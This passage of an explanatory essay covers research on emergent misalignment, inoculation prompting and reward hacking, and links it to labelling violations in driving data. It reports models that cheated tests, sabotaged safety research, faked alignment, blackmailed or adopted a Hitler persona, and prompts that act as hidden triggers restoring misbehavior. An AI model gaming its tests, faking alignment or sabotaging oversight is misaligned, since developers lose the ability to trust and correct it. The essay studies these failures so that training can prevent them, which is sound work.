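$$\Big(\frac{0.10}{0.01}\Big)^{5}\Big(\frac{0.90}{0.99}\Big)^{85}\approx 30$$

So the learner could conclude that drivers break a rule they still accept, although the stopping rate alone would suggest they don't accept it. If nobody objected, the evidence would favor a town without the rule by about 5,000 to one. This evidence reflects only local opinion, so objections from people outside the group, such as visiting drivers or crash investigators, would be better evidence of the danger.

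## Telling a language model that the violation was permitted

Text can include the reasons for a violation, which a speed trace does not record. Researchers can therefore put an explanation next to a violation in a language model's training data, then change the explanation without changing the violation. This differs from NAVSIM's forgiveness, which changes the violation's score, and from quality filters, which delete the violation.

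### The same insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on requests for ordinary code, paired with replies that each contained a security flaw the user had not requested and the reply did not mention. *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), recounts that the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a set of open-ended test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

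Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as showing examples to a class on secure programming. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. Because only the requests changed in the second dataset, the difference in the model's behavior had to come from them.

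Oddly, training a model on bad code can affect its medical advice. Soligo et al. (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn a narrow fault without the general one, but only if a term is added to the training objective. Without that term, general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances.

### Requesting the behavior during training

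Two groups turned the teaching example into a general method in October 2025 and named it inoculation prompting. It has four steps:

1. Keep the training responses as they are, including the unwanted behavior.
2. Add an instruction to the prompts that requests or describes that behavior.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered data.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) started with two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

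They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Harmful answers to unrelated questions almost disappeared, but the models still showed the narrow behavior they had been trained on, such as writing insecure code. A milder instruction describing a model whose code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

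In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the unwanted behavior itself in four tasks while the model still learned to do them.

| Task | Unwanted pattern in the data | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Solutions pass the one visible test and fail on other inputs | Write code that passes only the visible test | Two of four instructions gave better code than before training, although every example cheated |
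| Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always score high | Score reviews that mention ambiance higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Checking a user's math | The user is always right and gets praise | Treat the user's answer as correct | Most such instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Replies are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced abuse |

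Inoculation generally beat both ordinary training and adding a safety instruction only at the time of use. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse, so changing the prompt alone could not explain the results.

However, the wording could matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in the math task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six tested models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

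### Cheating on tests at Anthropic

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the method in conditions closer to commercial training. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where a model could score well by cheating the automatic tests, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Researchers call this reward hacking.

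Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated on the tasks, but Dubiński and colleagues report that their other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since used this method in training Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so correct solutions failed and only cheating passed. Models that learned to cheat without the framing became more misaligned on evaluations that included chances to blackmail someone or falsely incriminate a colleague. With the framing, models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

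Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, could not confirm the benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained a smaller model with six different prompts. It learned to cheat with all of them, and on two tests it was most misaligned when trained with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once and a comparable model averaged just 4.3% misaligned answers to begin with. Still, the benefit seen in production-like training may not appear elsewhere.

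The framing also works in models that have had other safety training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, including two that had already received alignment training.

### Why a reason could limit the spread

The usual explanation is that an act someone asked for says little about the character of whoever did it. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, that a malicious one plants a flaw in half of all programs, and that a well-meaning one leaves a flaw by accident in 1%. After seeing one unrequested flaw, the odds of malice are

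$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.50}{0.01}\approx 0.51$$

or a probability of about 34%. If a teacher asked for the flaw, both kinds of programmer would write it, the second fraction would be 1, and the probability would stay at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't explicitly calculate such odds, but it may have a similar effect if the model has already learned from other text that sabotage goes with bad character.

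Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that doesn't involve character. An example changes a model more in training when the model gave it a low probability. In a choice between two responses, the push toward the one in the data is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If an instruction raises $p$ from 5% to 90%, $1-p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the push shrinks in proportion. Training then does little to change the model's general behavior. This also explains the Spanish example, which doesn't involve character.

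Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four cases, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet inoculation still worked, so the lack of surprise can't have come entirely from what the model did before training. The model may have learned during training to connect the instruction with cheating.

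### A permission that becomes a switch

If the model learns to associate the instruction with the violation, it may misbehave whenever the instruction is present and behave well when it is absent. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and argue that it accounts for some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting. Any fixed phrase in the training data could have the same effect, even one that gives no reason for the behavior.

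Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed unwanted behavior too. In the insecure code test, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misalignment, while rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next removed its benefit. But in the test with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts strengthened both habits. Riché and Warncke mostly used one training run per condition, and they could not determine how much of the effect came from conditionalization.

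*Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared the explanations more directly by training copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. The table shows the share of harmful answers. The first column of results uses 41 questions unrelated to medicine, and the other two use a separate set of eight.

| Prompt during training | Prompt removed | Prompt restored | Untrained model with the same prompt |
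|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | – | – |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland | 14.3% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| 2,500 rewordings of the "evil" prompt | 16.7% | – | – |

The untrained model gave harmful answers to 3.7% of the 41 questions, so the fixed "evil" prompt removed essentially all of the increase. Neutral facts removed about two-thirds of the increase, slightly more than the rewordings did. The prompt's meaning and its exact repetition therefore both seem to matter.

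The last two columns compare the harm that remains after training. Restoring the "evil" prompt produced no more harm than the same prompt produces in an untrained model. But a model trained with neutral facts gave harmful answers 17% to 25% of the time when prompted with other factual statements it had never seen in training, while the untrained model gave none. Ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, often contain facts such as today's date.

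The bad medical advice also depended on the prompt. When the "evil" prompt was removed, the model's medical answers hardly resembled the bad advice in the training data (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). When it was restored, they resembled that advice about as closely (0.79) as the answers of a model trained without any prompt (0.77). Tan and colleagues had found that narrow habits persisted without the prompt, so how far inoculation also suppresses the original violation seems to depend on the model and the data.

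A legitimate-sounding reason can also become a trigger for harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset seven times. The resulting models gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, an average of 7.1% of their answers were harmful, even though the prompt stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o was much less affected, at 0.3%.

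In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models answered as Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format used for those answers. The researchers then added the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the prompt was absent, but restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. A second inoculation prompt worked better, and only close variants of it restored the persona.

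*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented word that marks when misbehavior is expected. The model often still misbehaved when the prompt was negated or the word was replaced with an English synonym, although the effect varied between training runs. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to bring the behavior back if it puts the model into an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behavior better than similarity of wording did, so a developer may not be able to tell which prompts are risky by reading them.

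Anthropic's setup differs in that its models learned from their own responses and reasoned before answering, and both differences may weaken the switch. In smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers under the original prompt 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's responses, and 11.6% when trained on its own. For a different model, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic measured its 75 to 90% reduction without the training prompt, so that figure doesn't measure how the models behave when a similar prompt is present.

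### Giving permission in advance

Only someone who controls the training can add an instruction to every training example. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could teach the model beforehand that cheating is acceptable, so that later training would do less harm. They generated about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, and trained Llama on them before the programming tasks.

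The model seemed to accept the idea, since it defended reward hacking in debates and rated its own cheating more favorably. After learning to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. An instruction in the training prompt still prevented most of the harm, although one version became unreliable.

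Training on documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning did change what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny suggest that such training can create a new association more easily than it can break the existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested one model on one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. For now, a model's statements about a violation are a poor guide to what it will learn from committing one.

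### Adding reasons to recorded violations

These experiments don't show why a real expert broke a rule. Researchers explained the same insecure code as material for a class, as the work of an evil assistant, or as the work of a model prone to subtle errors. All three explanations limited the spread of misbehavior, so the fact that an explanation works is not evidence that it is true. A developer who labels every rolling stop as permitted might get a better-behaved system without learning anything about the drivers.

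The label could also do harm, because inoculation depends on removing the instruction after training. An instruction that tells the model it is evil is unlikely to reappear, since few users say that. But suppose a developer labels recordings of rolled stops with "rolling was acceptable because the road was clear". The road will often be clear when the system drives, so the supposed reason will still apply. The system may learn to roll through every stop sign on a clear road, even if some of the recorded drivers rolled through only because they were looking for a house number. That would be appropriate only if the drivers had knowingly tolerated the risk and the developer accepted it too.

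For a mistake, an accurate label would be "the driver missed the sign". The experiment with subtle errors suggests that describing a fault can work as well as permitting it. The developer would still need to test the system with warnings about missed signs, because prompts with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the behavior back.

Normalized deviance is harder to label, because someone has to notice a behavior before describing it. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. That person doesn't need to find every example, though. In one test, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, each marked by a secret trigger, with 6,000 secure ones. An instruction saying that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" prevented most of the harm, without naming the trigger or identifying the bad examples. Similarly, a developer who suspected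 that some crews skipped a check could describe the habit without knowing which flights it affected.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a method called recontextualization. Researchers collect good responses written under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then train the model as if it had written them under instructions that allow misbehavior. The model learns to behave well even when misbehavior is allowed. For driving, this would mean pairing recordings of full stops with a statement that rolling stops are allowed.

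A label can also record how someone judged the behavior instead of a guess about its motive. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses labels for different kinds of evaluation to try to get better behavior under stronger oversight than the training data had. So far it has been tested in only two small trials. For pilots like the Bedford crew, a developer could mark which flights had an observer and ask the system for the observed behavior, without settling why the pilots skipped the check when alone.
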